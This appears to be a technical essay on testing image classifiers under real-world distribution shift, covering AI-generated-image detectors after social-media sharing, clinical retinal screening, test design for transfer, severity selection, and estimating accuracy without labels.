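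*Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models* (2024) used satellite images whose content changes over the years. With very small batches, the accuracy of methods that rely on normalisation statistics fell almost to chance. When the classes were also unbalanced, larger batches helped, but Tent, CoTTA and SAR ran out of memory before they matched the accuracy of the unadapted model. The paper's own method, which adapts only the final classification step, remained stable at every batch size.

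## Image detectors and medical classifiers in use

A detector of AI-generated images classifies each image as real or generated. Many detectors rely on faint traces that image generators leave in the pixels. For example, generators usually enlarge a small internal image in steps, which makes neighbouring pixels depend on one another in characteristic ways. The NPR detector compares pixels in two-by-two blocks to find this pattern. Resizing or compressing the image can erase the pattern without a noticeable change to the picture.

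Some new detectors still depend on fine detail. In *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection*, Sonoda and Srinivasan (2026) add high-frequency noise to an image and measure how much CLIP's internal representation of it changes. They expect the representation to change less for generated images than for photographs.

### Laboratory tests of detectors

The usual robustness test applies blur, noise, cropping, resizing or JPEG compression to the test images at set strengths and measures accuracy again. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most tests cover only resizing, compression and blur, and that some use only JPEG compression at quality 90, which is mild (lower numbers mean stronger compression). *TextRich* (2026), a benchmark of pictures that contain text, is a typical recent example. In its tests, blur left the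 NPR detector's accuracy almost unchanged, while JPEG compression reduced accuracy the most.

File formats can distort robustness tests. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examines a case in which heavy JPEG compression seemed to improve a detector's AUC. AUC is the probability that the detector gives a random generated image a higher "fake" score than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The real photographs in that dataset were already JPEG files, but the generated images were PNG files, which lose no detail. Compression therefore did less harm to the photographs at first. Correcting for the formats changed the AUC on clean images by at most 0.01, but it also changed the trend under compression, which robustness claims depend on. The generated images in *TextRich* are also PNG files and some of its real images are JPEGs, so its result may have the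 same problem.

### What sharing does to an image

For *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) uploaded 60,000 real and generated images to Facebook, X and Telegram and downloaded them again. Facebook shrank images wider than 720 pixels to that width and compressed all images, at a quality between 61 and 92 depending on the image. Telegram shrank images taller than 800 pixels to that height and compressed all images at quality 85. X allowed widths of up to 1,200 pixels, left images of up to 768 by 768 pixels untouched, and compressed the rest at quality 87.

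A popular picture goes through such steps repeatedly, and people also crop it or take screenshots that include the surrounding post. Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, collected almost 10,000 copies of 162 viral images. People had cropped roughly half the copies, and most of the JPEG files had a quality between 70 and 95. A test that applies one of these steps once doesn't show their combined effect, including any aliasing from repeated resizing.

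### Losses from processing and from new generators

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested the same images before and after sharing, which let them separate the effect of processing from the effect of an unfamiliar generator. They trained detectors on photographs and on images from StyleGAN2 and Stable Diffusion XL, but not Stable Diffusion 3. The table gives the proportion of generated images that each of four detectors recognised.

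| Detector | Stable Diffusion XL, original | Stable Diffusion XL, via Facebook | Stable Diffusion 3, original | Stable Diffusion 3, via Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 100% | 21% | 55% | 4% |
| R50-ND | 100% | 100% | 64% | 67% |
| P2G | 100% | 97% | 87% | 78% |
| CLIP-D | 100% | 98% | 84% | 76% |

NPR lost 79 points from Facebook's processing alone and 45 from the new generator alone. R50-ND, a ResNet-50 altered to preserve fine detail, lost 36 points from the new generator and none from Facebook's processing. Images from two older versions of Stable Diffusion serve as a check because they fall within X's size limit and X leaves them untouched. NPR's detection rate on them changed by at most one point.

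A detector that is robust on one generator's images may not be robust on another's. P2G looks robust in the table, but its detection rate on StyleGAN2's artificial faces fell from 93% to 2% after the images passed through Facebook, while CLIP-D's fell from 94% to 80%. Both detectors use CLIP's representation of the image. Dell'Anna and colleagues think P2G failed because, unlike CLIP-D, it wasn't trained with JPEG compression. If so, training with synthetic corruption protected CLIP-D against real processing.

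Such training isn't sufficient. Another detector, MISLNet, was trained on compressed, blurred and rescaled images. After Facebook's processing, it identified 78% of the faces from StyleGAN3, another new generator, as fake, up from none. But it also flagged 59% of one set of real faces as fake, up from 1%. Its detection rate had risen because it labelled more images as fake, both real and generated.

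Li and colleagues tested harsher processing with RRDataset, which contains 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. They sent each image two to six times through services such as WhatsApp, WeChat and Instagram. Separately, they printed each image or displayed it on a screen or projector, then scanned or photographed the result. They had fine-tuned almost all the specialist detectors on part of the dataset, so unfamiliar generators can't explain much of the decline. The table again shows the share of generated images that the detectors recognised.

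| Detector | Original | After sharing | After scanning or photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 98.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o, without fine-tuning | 96.3% | 79.4% | 69.2% |
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.5% | 92.8% | 64.3% |
| DIRE | 89.7% | 90.3% | 1.4% |
| AIDE | 79.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% |

SAFE recognised the most originals but was almost useless on shared images because it called nearly all of them real. DRCT-ConvB and DIRE still performed well on shared images, but DIRE failed completely on scans and photographs. AIDE, the weakest of the five detectors on the originals, was the best on scans and photographs. A developer would therefore choose different detectors for checking newspaper pages and checking messages.

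Processing leaves some usable evidence that an image was generated. People who looked at everyday scenes recognised 65% of the original generated images but only 47% of the shared ones. After studying a few examples, they recognised 66% of the shared ones. They also correctly identified more of the shared real photographs, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious.

New generators also reduce detector performance. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected images from X posts that users had annotated with fact checks. Specialised detectors and vision-language models both became steadily worse over time at separating generated images from authentic ones. The researchers attribute this decline to newer generators. All the images came from X, so changes in image processing are a less likely explanation, though X could have altered its software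 during the period.

### Simulated and real resharing

Guillaro and colleagues tested whether a more careful simulation predicts results on real copies. They measured the cropping and compression of the viral copies, then wrote software that simulates up to five rounds of resharing. The software randomly crops, resizes and compresses each image, with compression settings drawn to match those of the real copies. They applied it to 100 photographs and 1,000 generated images, making 124 copies of each.

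The next table gives each detector's balanced accuracy on one randomly chosen copy of each image. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on real images and accuracy on generated ones, so guessing scores 50%. The DRCT tested here is a different version from DRCT-ConvB.

| Detector | Simulated copies | Real copies |
|---|---|---|
| B-Free | 88.4% | 78.4% |
| D3 | 74.5% | 66.4% |
| CO-SPY | 74.4% | 64.4% |
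| CoDE | 65.9% | 57.2% |
| DMID | 63.3% | 55.9% |
| DRCT | 57.9% | 57.8% |
| Average | 70.7% | 63.4% |

The simulation overestimated accuracy by about seven points but ranked the three best detectors correctly. The other three were within two points of one another on real copies, so their order means little. Resharing may not explain the whole seven-point gap, because the viral images also came from different sources.

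An improvement developed on the simulated copies carried over to the real ones. When several copies of a picture exist, a fact-checker can combine the detector's scores, but badly degraded copies add mostly noise. Guillaro and colleagues therefore estimate each copy's quality q with a separate program and replace the detector's score l with

$$\hat{l} = \ln\frac{P(l \mid q,\ \text{generated})}{P(l \mid q,\ \text{real})}$$

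The method adds up the corrected scores and classifies the picture as generated if the total is positive. If a copy is so degraded that real and generated images tend to receive the same scores, the ratio is close to 1 and its logarithm is close to 0, so that copy has little effect on the total.

They fitted these probabilities on simulated copies only. Compared with averaging the scores, the method raised balanced accuracy by 8.4 points on simulated copies and by 7.3 on real ones, from 63.0% to 70.3%. Fitting it on real copies instead raised this only slightly, to 71.4%. This is one of the clearer cases of a gain that transfers, perhaps because the simulation imitated measured damage. However, CO-SPY's accuracy on real copies fell by about three points.

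### Images from public circulation

Studies of images in circulation come closer to a detector's actual work, but they separate the causes of failure less clearly. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, by Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), contains 1,975 images with realistic faces, along with video and audio. Users of social media or TrueMedia.org, a free checking service, flagged this material in 2024 as possibly manipulated. Labellers used original sources, published fact checks and visible signs of generation to classify 1,208 of the images as fake and 767 as real.

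Three openly available detectors had AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on the datasets in their original publications. On the flagged images, their AUCs were 0.52 to 0.56, little better than guessing. One detector, UFD, classified 99% of the real images as fake, and another, NPR, missed 71% of the fakes. The images had been through unknown processing, came from newer generators and were probably harder than average, because people tend to submit pictures they can't judge themselves. The study doesn't measure how much each of these factors contributed.

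Some of the failure was avoidable. The best commercial detector reached 82% accuracy in the main results, or 86% in the supplement. Chandra and colleagues also fine-tuned the open detectors on 60% of the data, but UFD reached only 63% because it labelled every image fake. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, trained the same kind of detector with better settings and reached 81%. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (2025) introduces a test set from four social media platforms and reports an average gain of 26.87% in AUC across four types of detector.

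For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed news events and online claims, rather than relying on users' reports, to collect 600 generated or edited images that had circulated publicly. They also collected 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. On average, ten specialised visual detectors recognised 28% of the generated images and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. All ten had lower balanced accuracy on this set than their averages on eight other benchmarks, with one detector falling from 95.0% to 60.6%.

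Screenshots explain only a little of this. Yu and colleagues kept two versions of 126 images, the original file with its surrounding text or buttons and a crop of the picture alone. Cropping raised the ten detectors' average detection rate from 22% to 27%. Local editing is another likely cause. One picture, submitted as proof that a fire hazard was gone, was a real photograph with two parked vehicles edited out, so most of the scene was authentic.

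General-purpose models did better, recognising 52% of the generated images with 6% false alarms, but they relied partly on evidence other than the picture itself. Cropping lowered GPT-5.6-sol's detection rate on the 126 images from 62% to 34%, probably because captions and watermarks had helped it. Another model rejected a picture of the burning Hollywood sign partly because it knew the sign had survived the fire. Such knowledge is useful for fact-checking, but not for events that nobody has reported yet.

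### False alarms when generated images are rare

These benchmarks contain about as many generated images as real ones, or more. If generated images are rare in use, even a low false-alarm rate produces many mistakes. Let π be the share of images that are generated, r the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The precision, which is the share of flagged images that really are generated, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

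Suppose a platform checks a million images, 10,000 (1%) of them AI-generated. The first two rows use invented rates for a detector in the laboratory and in use, and the other two use rates from WildAIGC-Bench.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Generated images flagged | Real images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| In use | 70% | 5% | 7,000 | 49,500 | 12% |
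| Average visual detector | 27.6% | 11.6% | 2,760 | 114,840 | 2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 6,000 | about 15,500 | 28% |

Most of the drop in precision comes from the increase in false alarms. If the detection rate fell to 70% but false alarms stayed at 1%, precision would still be 41%. The last two rows are only a rough guide, because the benchmark's photographs match its fakes in subject, and a detector may make more or fewer mistakes on holiday pictures.

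Precision measured on a benchmark of mostly fake images can be especially misleading. The commercial detector with 82% accuracy on Deepfake-Eval-2024 had a precision of 99% and detected 71% of the fakes. Since 61% of the images were fake, these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.1%. At those rates, if only 1% of images were fake, its precision would be about 40%, or between 30% and 56% allowing for rounding in the published figures.

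### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

A classifier used in a clinic may reject a poor image instead of classifying it. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) reports observations of and interviews with staff at 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses photographed patients' retinas and a classifier checked the images for eye damage caused by diabetes. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images because they fell below a quality threshold. Poor lighting was an important cause, since some clinics had no room that staff could darken properly. Patients whose images were rejected might have to travel to see a specialist, and slow internet connections also delayed results.

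A test on artificially darkened or blurred retinal images that counts only right and wrong answers would miss much of this problem. Rejecting a bad image may prevent a wrong diagnosis, but it also creates work for nurses and specialists. Suppose a system recognises 90% of the patients with the disease when their images are acceptable, and rejects the images of one patient in five. Suppose also that the disease is equally common among patients whose images are accepted and rejected. With the same classifier, the screening programme finds 72% of the disease (0.9 × 0.8) if none of the rejected patients sees a specialist, and 92% (0.72 + 0.2) if they all see one who makes no mistakes.

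The rejection rate doesn't show that the classifier became less accurate on the images it accepted. The clinics also differed from a laboratory in their patients, equipment and working routines, so even a measured drop in accuracy would not by itself show that poor image quality was the cause.

Alhamoud and colleagues found a small loss of clean accuracy on tissue slides from a new hospital, which is a fairly good result for transfer between sites. But hospitals can differ in their patients, slide preparation and scanners, and adding blur or noise to the old slides would not reproduce all of those differences.

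### A plant-disease classifier

Diagnosing crop disease from farmers' phones raises similar questions. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) describes a very small network that identifies diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. The network scored 99.52% on test images from a collection of 12,432 photographs taken in two districts of Bangladesh. Converting it to integer arithmetic for cheap hardware lowered the score by only 0.22 points.

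The team used ordinary smartphones to photograph plants from real farms, but under favourable conditions. Agronomists had already identified the diseased plots, and the team harvested the specimens before photographing them. A farmer is more likely to photograph a plant still in the ground, perhaps with an early infection or a disease that isn't on the list. Blurring or darkening the photographs could test how well the network handles camera shake or poor light, but would not add any of these cases.

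Mandal and colleagues also report 98.71% and 99.05% on two datasets that other researchers collected. Those datasets have 21 and 5 classes, while the original network has 12, so the scores must come from new networks trained on each dataset. The scores show that the design works for other crops and collections, but they don't measure how the original classifier would do on photographs from a new source.

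## Designing a test of transfer

To learn how the plant-disease network would do on photographs from a new source, its developers would have to run the trained network on such photographs without changing it. A test of transfer for corruptions works the same way. The developer makes a classifier robust to some conditions and then, without changing it further, measures whether the gain extends to conditions she didn't use.

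Suppose she is building a classifier that sorts ships by type for a harbour camera. She could proceed like this:

1. List the conditions the camera will meet and estimate roughly how often each occurs.
2. Assign some types of condition to tuning. She may train on these and use them to choose settings, such as the strength of added noise.
3. Hold out all the other types, along with real photographs from a source that is absent from the training data.
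4. Freeze the model.
5. Run the frozen model on everything she held out, next to a baseline that differs only in lacking the intervention.
6. Report the result for each condition separately, with the accuracy on clean images.

| Condition | Where it arises | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Camera shake in wind, noise at dusk | Lens and sensor | Tuning |
| Strong compression | Processing in the camera | Tuning |
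| Fog, rain and snow | Environment | Held out, simulated and real |
| Blocks of the picture lost by the radio link | Transmission | Held out, simulated |
| A second harbour | All of these | Held out, real |

When freezing the model, the developer should fix its number format and resizing software as well as its weights, so that the test uses the version that will run on the camera. In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) tested 26 crowd-counting networks on 23 corruptions and four datasets. Converting the networks from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers changed which one had the lowest error on corrupted pictures in two of the datasets.

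### Why new images are not enough

The standard practice of testing on held-out images doesn't test transfer if the same corruption appears in training and testing. For example, a network that Geirhos and colleagues trained specifically on salt-and-pepper noise did well on new images with that noise but failed on images with uniform noise. Testing it only on new images with salt-and-pepper noise would have missed this failure.

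Holding out a single corruption may not be enough, since training on one kind of noise can also help with others, so the developer holds out all weather conditions and not just fog. If she sees a poor result in fog and changes the training to improve it, fog has become a tuning condition, and she needs a new held-out condition to test transfer.

A developer who expects fog should train the final network on fog. During testing, she can still hold out each type of corruption in turn, retrain, and measure how well the network handles the missing type. This estimates how the product will handle a condition that nobody thought to list, though the final network will differ from the ones she tested because it trains on every type. To find out whether simulated fog helps in real fog, she needs to compare two versions of the network, one trained with simulated fog and one without, on photographs from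 real foggy days.

### Choosing corruptions that differ

To decide which corruptions count as one type, the developer can check whether training on one helps with another. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, use an overlap score based on three networks with the same architecture. Network m₁ trains on corruption c₁, network m₂ trains on c₂, and a standard network trains only on clean images. If $R_c^m$ is the accuracy of network m under corruption c divided by its clean accuracy, the score is

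$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{\mathrm{std}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{\mathrm{std}}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{\mathrm{std}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{\mathrm{std}}}\right)\right\}$$

Each fraction is the gain from training on the other corruption divided by the gain from training on the corruption itself. Suppose the standard network keeps 40% of its accuracy under c₁ and 50% under c₂. Training on c₁ raises these figures to 90% and 70%, and training on c₂ raises them to 60% and 80%. The fraction is (70 − 50)/(80 − 50) = 0.67 for c₂ and (60 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 0.40 for c₁, and the overlap is their mean, 0.53.

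Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair among 40 corruptions and grouped corruptions with similar patterns of overlap. This produced five easily recognised categories and a sixth that is a mixture. The five are spatial transformations, blurs, changes of lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions. Across the 21 networks they tested, accuracy losses under two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different categories. A category is therefore a sensible unit to hold out.

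They then assembled thousands of small benchmarks at random and measured how well the accuracy loss on each one predicted the loss on five natural shifts. Benchmarks of six corruptions from only two categories had an average correlation of 0.668 with the natural shifts. The average rose to 0.716 with one corruption from each of the six categories, and to 0.748 with three from each. When they took benchmarks with two corruptions per category and swapped corruptions until some categories dominated, the correlation fell from 0.740 to 0.680.

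ImageNet-Syn2Nat is one of the balanced selections of 18 corruptions, chosen because the corruptions within each category overlap as little as possible. The table compares it with ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, a related benchmark of gradually changing image sequences.

| Natural shift | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, lower and higher correlation | ImageNet-Syn2Nat |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.561, 0.642 | 0.726 |
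| ImageNet-R | 0.437, 0.565 | 0.691 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.511, 0.641 | 0.713 |
| ObjectNet | 0.807, 0.823 | 0.814 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.857, 0.920 | 0.794 |
| Mean | 0.650, 0.702 | 0.748 |

The mean correlation improved modestly, from 0.702 to 0.748, or from 0.49 to 0.56 when squared. On ImageNetV2, the new selection did worse than both older benchmarks, and Laugros and colleagues leave the reason open. With 21 networks, a single correlation near 0.75 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.89, although comparing benchmarks on the same networks is more precise than this interval suggests.

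These correlations are also based on the plain drop in accuracy, not effective robustness. Laugros and colleagues state that their networks had similar in-distribution accuracy, but they range from a ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101 with extensive pretraining, so differences in general quality may still explain some of the agreement. On ImageNetV2, Taori and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24 after adjusting for in-distribution accuracy. The two studies used different models, but the large gap between their results is a good reason to use the categories to choose varied corruptions and not to treat the resulting score as a forecast.

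Hasan and Peng looked for redundant corruptions without training any networks on them. They recorded how much each of their 23 corruptions raised the error of every network on every dataset, then correlated these profiles. Only one of the 253 pairs, lens flare and haze, exceeded 0.90, with a correlation of 0.944. Seven more fell between 0.80 and 0.90. Lens flare and haze come from different families in the benchmark, and Hasan and Peng kept both because haze calls for a different remedy from a flaw in the lens. In a test of transfer, though, a developer who tunes on lens flare should be wary of presenting haze as an unrelated condition.

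A list of conditions can also leave out a whole part of the imaging process. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) classifies each degradation by where it originates (environment, sensor and optics, image processing, or transmission) and by its main visible effect, such as blur or noise. Blur can come from a badly focused lens, a moving camera or excessive noise removal, and a system that withstands one of these may fail under another. In the paper's tests of object detectors, camera and system failures caused abrupt performance losses that the usual corruptions represent poorly. The taxonomy assigns one main cause to each degradation, so it doesn't describe a picture that is dark, compressed and blurred by camera shake all at once.

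### Choosing severities

Corruptions at the same severity level in ImageNet-C don't all damage an image equally. Becker and colleagues applied such corruptions to everyday photographs and compared the results with the originals. Their measures included the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the average squared change in pixel values grows, and LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look and rises as the damage increases.

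| Corruption | PSNR at severity 1, 3 and 5 (decibels) | LPIPS at severity 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 28.1, 26.7, 24.4 | 0.22, 0.29, 0.42 |
| Gaussian noise | 22.3, 15.8, 10.6 | 0.33, 0.51, 0.66 |
| Fog | 13.9, 12.3, 11.8 | 0.21, 0.31, 0.40 |
| Elastic distortion | 14.4, 18.7, 18.2 | 0.42, 0.21, 0.40 |

Elastic distortion is weaker at severity 3 than at severity 1 by both PSNR and LPIPS. The two measures also rank corruptions differently. By PSNR, the mildest fog does more damage than the strongest JPEG compression, with about 11 times the squared error. By LPIPS, the compression changes the picture twice as much as the fog. Becker and colleagues present these figures as descriptions of the damage, not predictions of how hard a picture will be for a model. Both measures need the clean original, so they can't be computed for a photograph taken in real fog. The developer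 should at least publish the settings behind each level, because a label such as "severity 3" means little without them.

Testing at one severity can also favour the wrong model. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tests more than 40 classifiers on pictures from an image generator. Small additions to the generator's weights control how strongly each picture shows one of 14 changes, such as snow, fog or a painted style. Among the architectures compared, a standard vision transformer lost the least accuracy when the painted style was weak but lost more than the others when it was strong. In cartoon style, the ranking stayed the same at every strength.

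They also record each picture's failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier gets it wrong. Failures accumulated gradually in snow, but in cartoon style many occurred at about the same strength, possibly because classifiers began to predict "comic book", an ImageNet class. An average over severities would hide that difference. The difference matters for the harbour camera, whose accuracy could decline steadily as fog thickens or collapse at a visibility that occurs every week.

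At high strength, an image generator may stop drawing the intended object, so Dünkel and colleagues filter the generated pictures. Their filter removed 88% of the pictures that no longer showed the right class and 12% of those that did. A simpler filter removed 36% of the correct pictures, many of them hard to classify, which made classifiers look more robust. The same classifier also scored lower on a set of real photographs of weather than on the generated ones. Dünkel and colleagues attribute this partly to other faults in the real photographs, such as noise and poor image quality. But real bad weather often causes those faults, so a test that isolates the weather may be too optimistic.

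Hasan and Peng tried to make simulated weather realistic by matching it to photographs. They required the contrast and colour saturation of simulated rain, and the brightness and saturation of simulated snow, to fall within the middle 80% of values from real rainy or snowy pictures. This rules out absurd settings, but a picture can have the right contrast without looking like rain. They say the match doesn't show that rankings carry over to real weather, and they haven't tested combinations such as low light with motion blur.

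### Held-out hospitals, cameras and regions

Tests on natural shifts also need to hold out whole sources of data. If a developer splits camera-trap photographs at random, pictures of the same tree from the same angle appear in both the training and test sets, and a network can do well by learning which animals visit that tree. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues hold out some of the 323 camera traps that took their 203,029 wildlife photographs, and they split a dataset of wheat fields by country.

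In WILDS, satellite image classifiers are trained on images from before 2013, tuned on images from 2013 to 2015, and tested on images from 2016 onward. This imitates deployment, where a classifier can learn only from past data. The score is the accuracy in the worst region. In one of Koh and colleagues' examples, a model was 55.3% accurate in the Americas and 32.8% accurate in Africa, so its score was 32.8%. Researchers still use these splits, for example in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025).

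A dataset can contain many images from only a few sources. The tumour dataset has 455,954 image patches, but they come from only five hospitals. A test on one held-out hospital can measure accuracy there very precisely but reveal little about how much accuracy varies between hospitals.

### Uncertainty across shifts and training runs

The same difficulty affects any average over shifts. Suppose an intervention changes accuracy by +6, +5, +1, −2 and −5 points on five held-out shifts. The average gain is +1 point. The deviations from it are 5, 4, 0, −3 and −6, so the standard deviation across shifts is

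$$s=\sqrt{\frac{25+16+0+9+36}{4}}\approx 4.6$$

With five shifts, the 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 2.78 × 4.6/√5, or about ±5.8 points, so the intervention might help by almost 7 points on a typical shift or hurt by almost 5.

Collecting more images would hardly narrow this interval. If the limited number of test images gives each of the five gains a standard error of 1.5 points, removing that error entirely would shrink the interval only from ±5.8 to about ±5.4. Testing 20 shifts with the same spread would shrink it to ±2.2. These intervals assume that the shifts are like random draws from the conditions in use, which is rarely true of five datasets chosen for convenience.

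The developer may need an average weighted by how common each condition is at the harbour, rather than a simple average. If the −5 is for fog, half of the harbour's pictures are foggy, and the other four conditions share the rest equally, the expected gain is −1.25 points. She can calculate this only if the report gives the result for each condition separately.

Training adds another source of variation. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger pretrained network, 30 times. They tested all the networks on ObjectNet and on ImageNet-C at its highest severity.

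| Test images | ResNet-50, mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT, mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. Training can produce many networks that are equally accurate on the ordinary test but behave differently under other conditions, and the training data and that test don't determine which one it produces. Picking the seed with the best ImageNet score wouldn't help much, since that score was only weakly related to accuracy under corruption.

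A developer can easily mistake this variation for a robustness gain. If they compare one ResNet-50 with an intervention to one without, chance differences between seeds alone give the gap under pixelation a standard deviation of 2.4 × √2 = 3.4 points, so a gain of five points could be luck. Averaging over five seeds for each version would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.5 points. The seed matters much less on ObjectNet, so a developer who uses single runs is more likely to mistake chance for a gain on the synthetic test than on the natural one.

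The problem also appeared with medical equipment. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, varying only the seed in fine-tuning. The networks' accuracy varied more on pictures from a camera type absent from training than on the ordinary test set. Two of the networks had similarly reliable confidence scores on pictures from the familiar cameras but clearly different scores on pictures from the new one.

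### Estimating accuracy without labels

Networks trained with different random seeds also disagree more often under a shift. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, pairs of ResNet-50s gave different answers for 16% of ImageNet pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures. Counting disagreements requires no labels, so it may be a way to estimate accuracy on pictures from the harbour before anyone labels them.

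*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) gives a method for estimating accuracy on shifted images. For many pairs of networks, the developer plots how often the two agree on shifted images against how often they agree on ordinary ones. When accuracy follows a line under the shift, agreement usually does too, and for neural networks the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. The developer can therefore fit the agreement line without labels and use it to predict accuracy. For example, if the line on the probit scale has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.6, a network with 90% in-distribution accuracy (a probit of 1.28) has a predicted probit of 0.9 × 1.28 − 0.6 = 0.55 under the shift, or 71% accuracy.

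If agreement doesn't follow a line, the developer knows not to trust the estimate. The estimate can still be wrong when agreement does follow a line, and the paper doesn't claim that the pattern is universal. For example, if every network has learned to recognise ferries by one company's blue paint, they will all agree, wrongly, that a blue tanker is a ferry.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022), needs only one network. The developer takes labelled images from the original source and finds the threshold t at which the share of images with confidence below t equals the network's error rate on those images. With an error rate of 10%, t might be 0.62. If 27% of the harbour pictures have confidence below 0.62, the estimated error rate on the harbour pictures is 27%.

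Estimating performance from a network's confidence fails when a shift makes the network confidently wrong. The estimate's accuracy also depends on how one measures confidence. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that, in one test on heart images, estimates from ATC, one such method, were off by an average of 3.2 points when they used the probability of the most likely class and by 18.8 when they used energy, another common score. Without labels from the new source, a developer can't tell whether her estimate is close or far off.

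A shift in the mix of classes can also make an estimator less accurate. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares two methods, POT and AC, as the mix of predicted classes moves away from the mix in training. POT uses the training mix as its reference, and most of its estimates stayed within 10 points of the true error rate. AC was more sensitive to the change.

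Another approach reweights labelled images to match the new conditions. If a classifier is right on 90% of clear images and 60% of foggy ones, and 60% of the new images are foggy, its expected accuracy is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 72%. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, such methods commonly assume that only the mix of images changes, not the relationship between an image and its label.

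That assumption can fail without any visible change in the images. At dusk, a small dark outline may nearly always be a tug in one harbour and a pilot boat in another. The images could be identical, so any method that uses only images must give the same estimate for both harbours, although the classifier is right in one and wrong in the other. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that estimating how compatible the training and test labels are generally requires test labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for classifiers that return a set of possible classes. If the shift can take any form, old labels and new unlabelled images aren't enough, but a labelled sample of the new images is.

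### A small labelled sample

Such a sample doesn't have to be large. If the developer labels 200 random pictures from the harbour camera and the classifier is right on 150, its accuracy is 75%, give or take 6 points. If ATC had predicted 90%, that would be enough to reject its estimate. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

Running both versions of the classifier on the same labeled pictures gives a more precise comparison than running each on a separate sample. Suppose that, out of 200 pictures, the new version is right on 21 that the old one gets wrong, and wrong on 9 that the old one gets right. The gain is (21 − 9)/200, or 6 points, with a margin of error of about 5.3 points. With a separate sample of 200 pictures for each version, the margin would be about 8 points, and the tester couldn't rule out that the new version is worse.

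The test pictures have to represent what the camera captures in deployment. Two hundred consecutive frames of one ferry are closer to one observation than to 200, and a sample from July is weak evidence of how the classifier will perform in November fog. Labeling only the pictures on which the classifier is unsure will miss its confident mistakes.

Errors in the new labels can also look like an effect of the shift. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026), one example has symmetric noise at a rate β in the new labels, so that even a perfect classifier scores only 1 − β. If there are K classes and the true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy is

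$$a_{\text{measured}} = a(1-\beta) + (1-a)\frac{\beta}{K-1}$$

A ten-class classifier might be right on 95% of pictures in both the laboratory and the harbour. If 1% of the laboratory labels are wrong, it scores 94.1% there. If 8% of the harbour labels are wrong because the ships are small and dim, it scores 87.4% there, and appears to have lost almost seven points although its accuracy hasn't changed. Random label errors do less harm to comparisons between models on the same pictures, since they shrink every difference by the same proportion, about 9% for the harbour pictures.

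Labelling errors do more harm when they resemble the classifier's own. If people and the classifier both mistake pilot boats for tugs at dusk, the classifier's mistakes will be counted as correct and the measured accuracy will be too high. Asking more people to look at the same dim picture may not help, but checking the labels against the harbour's arrival records would help, because those records don't depend on the picture.

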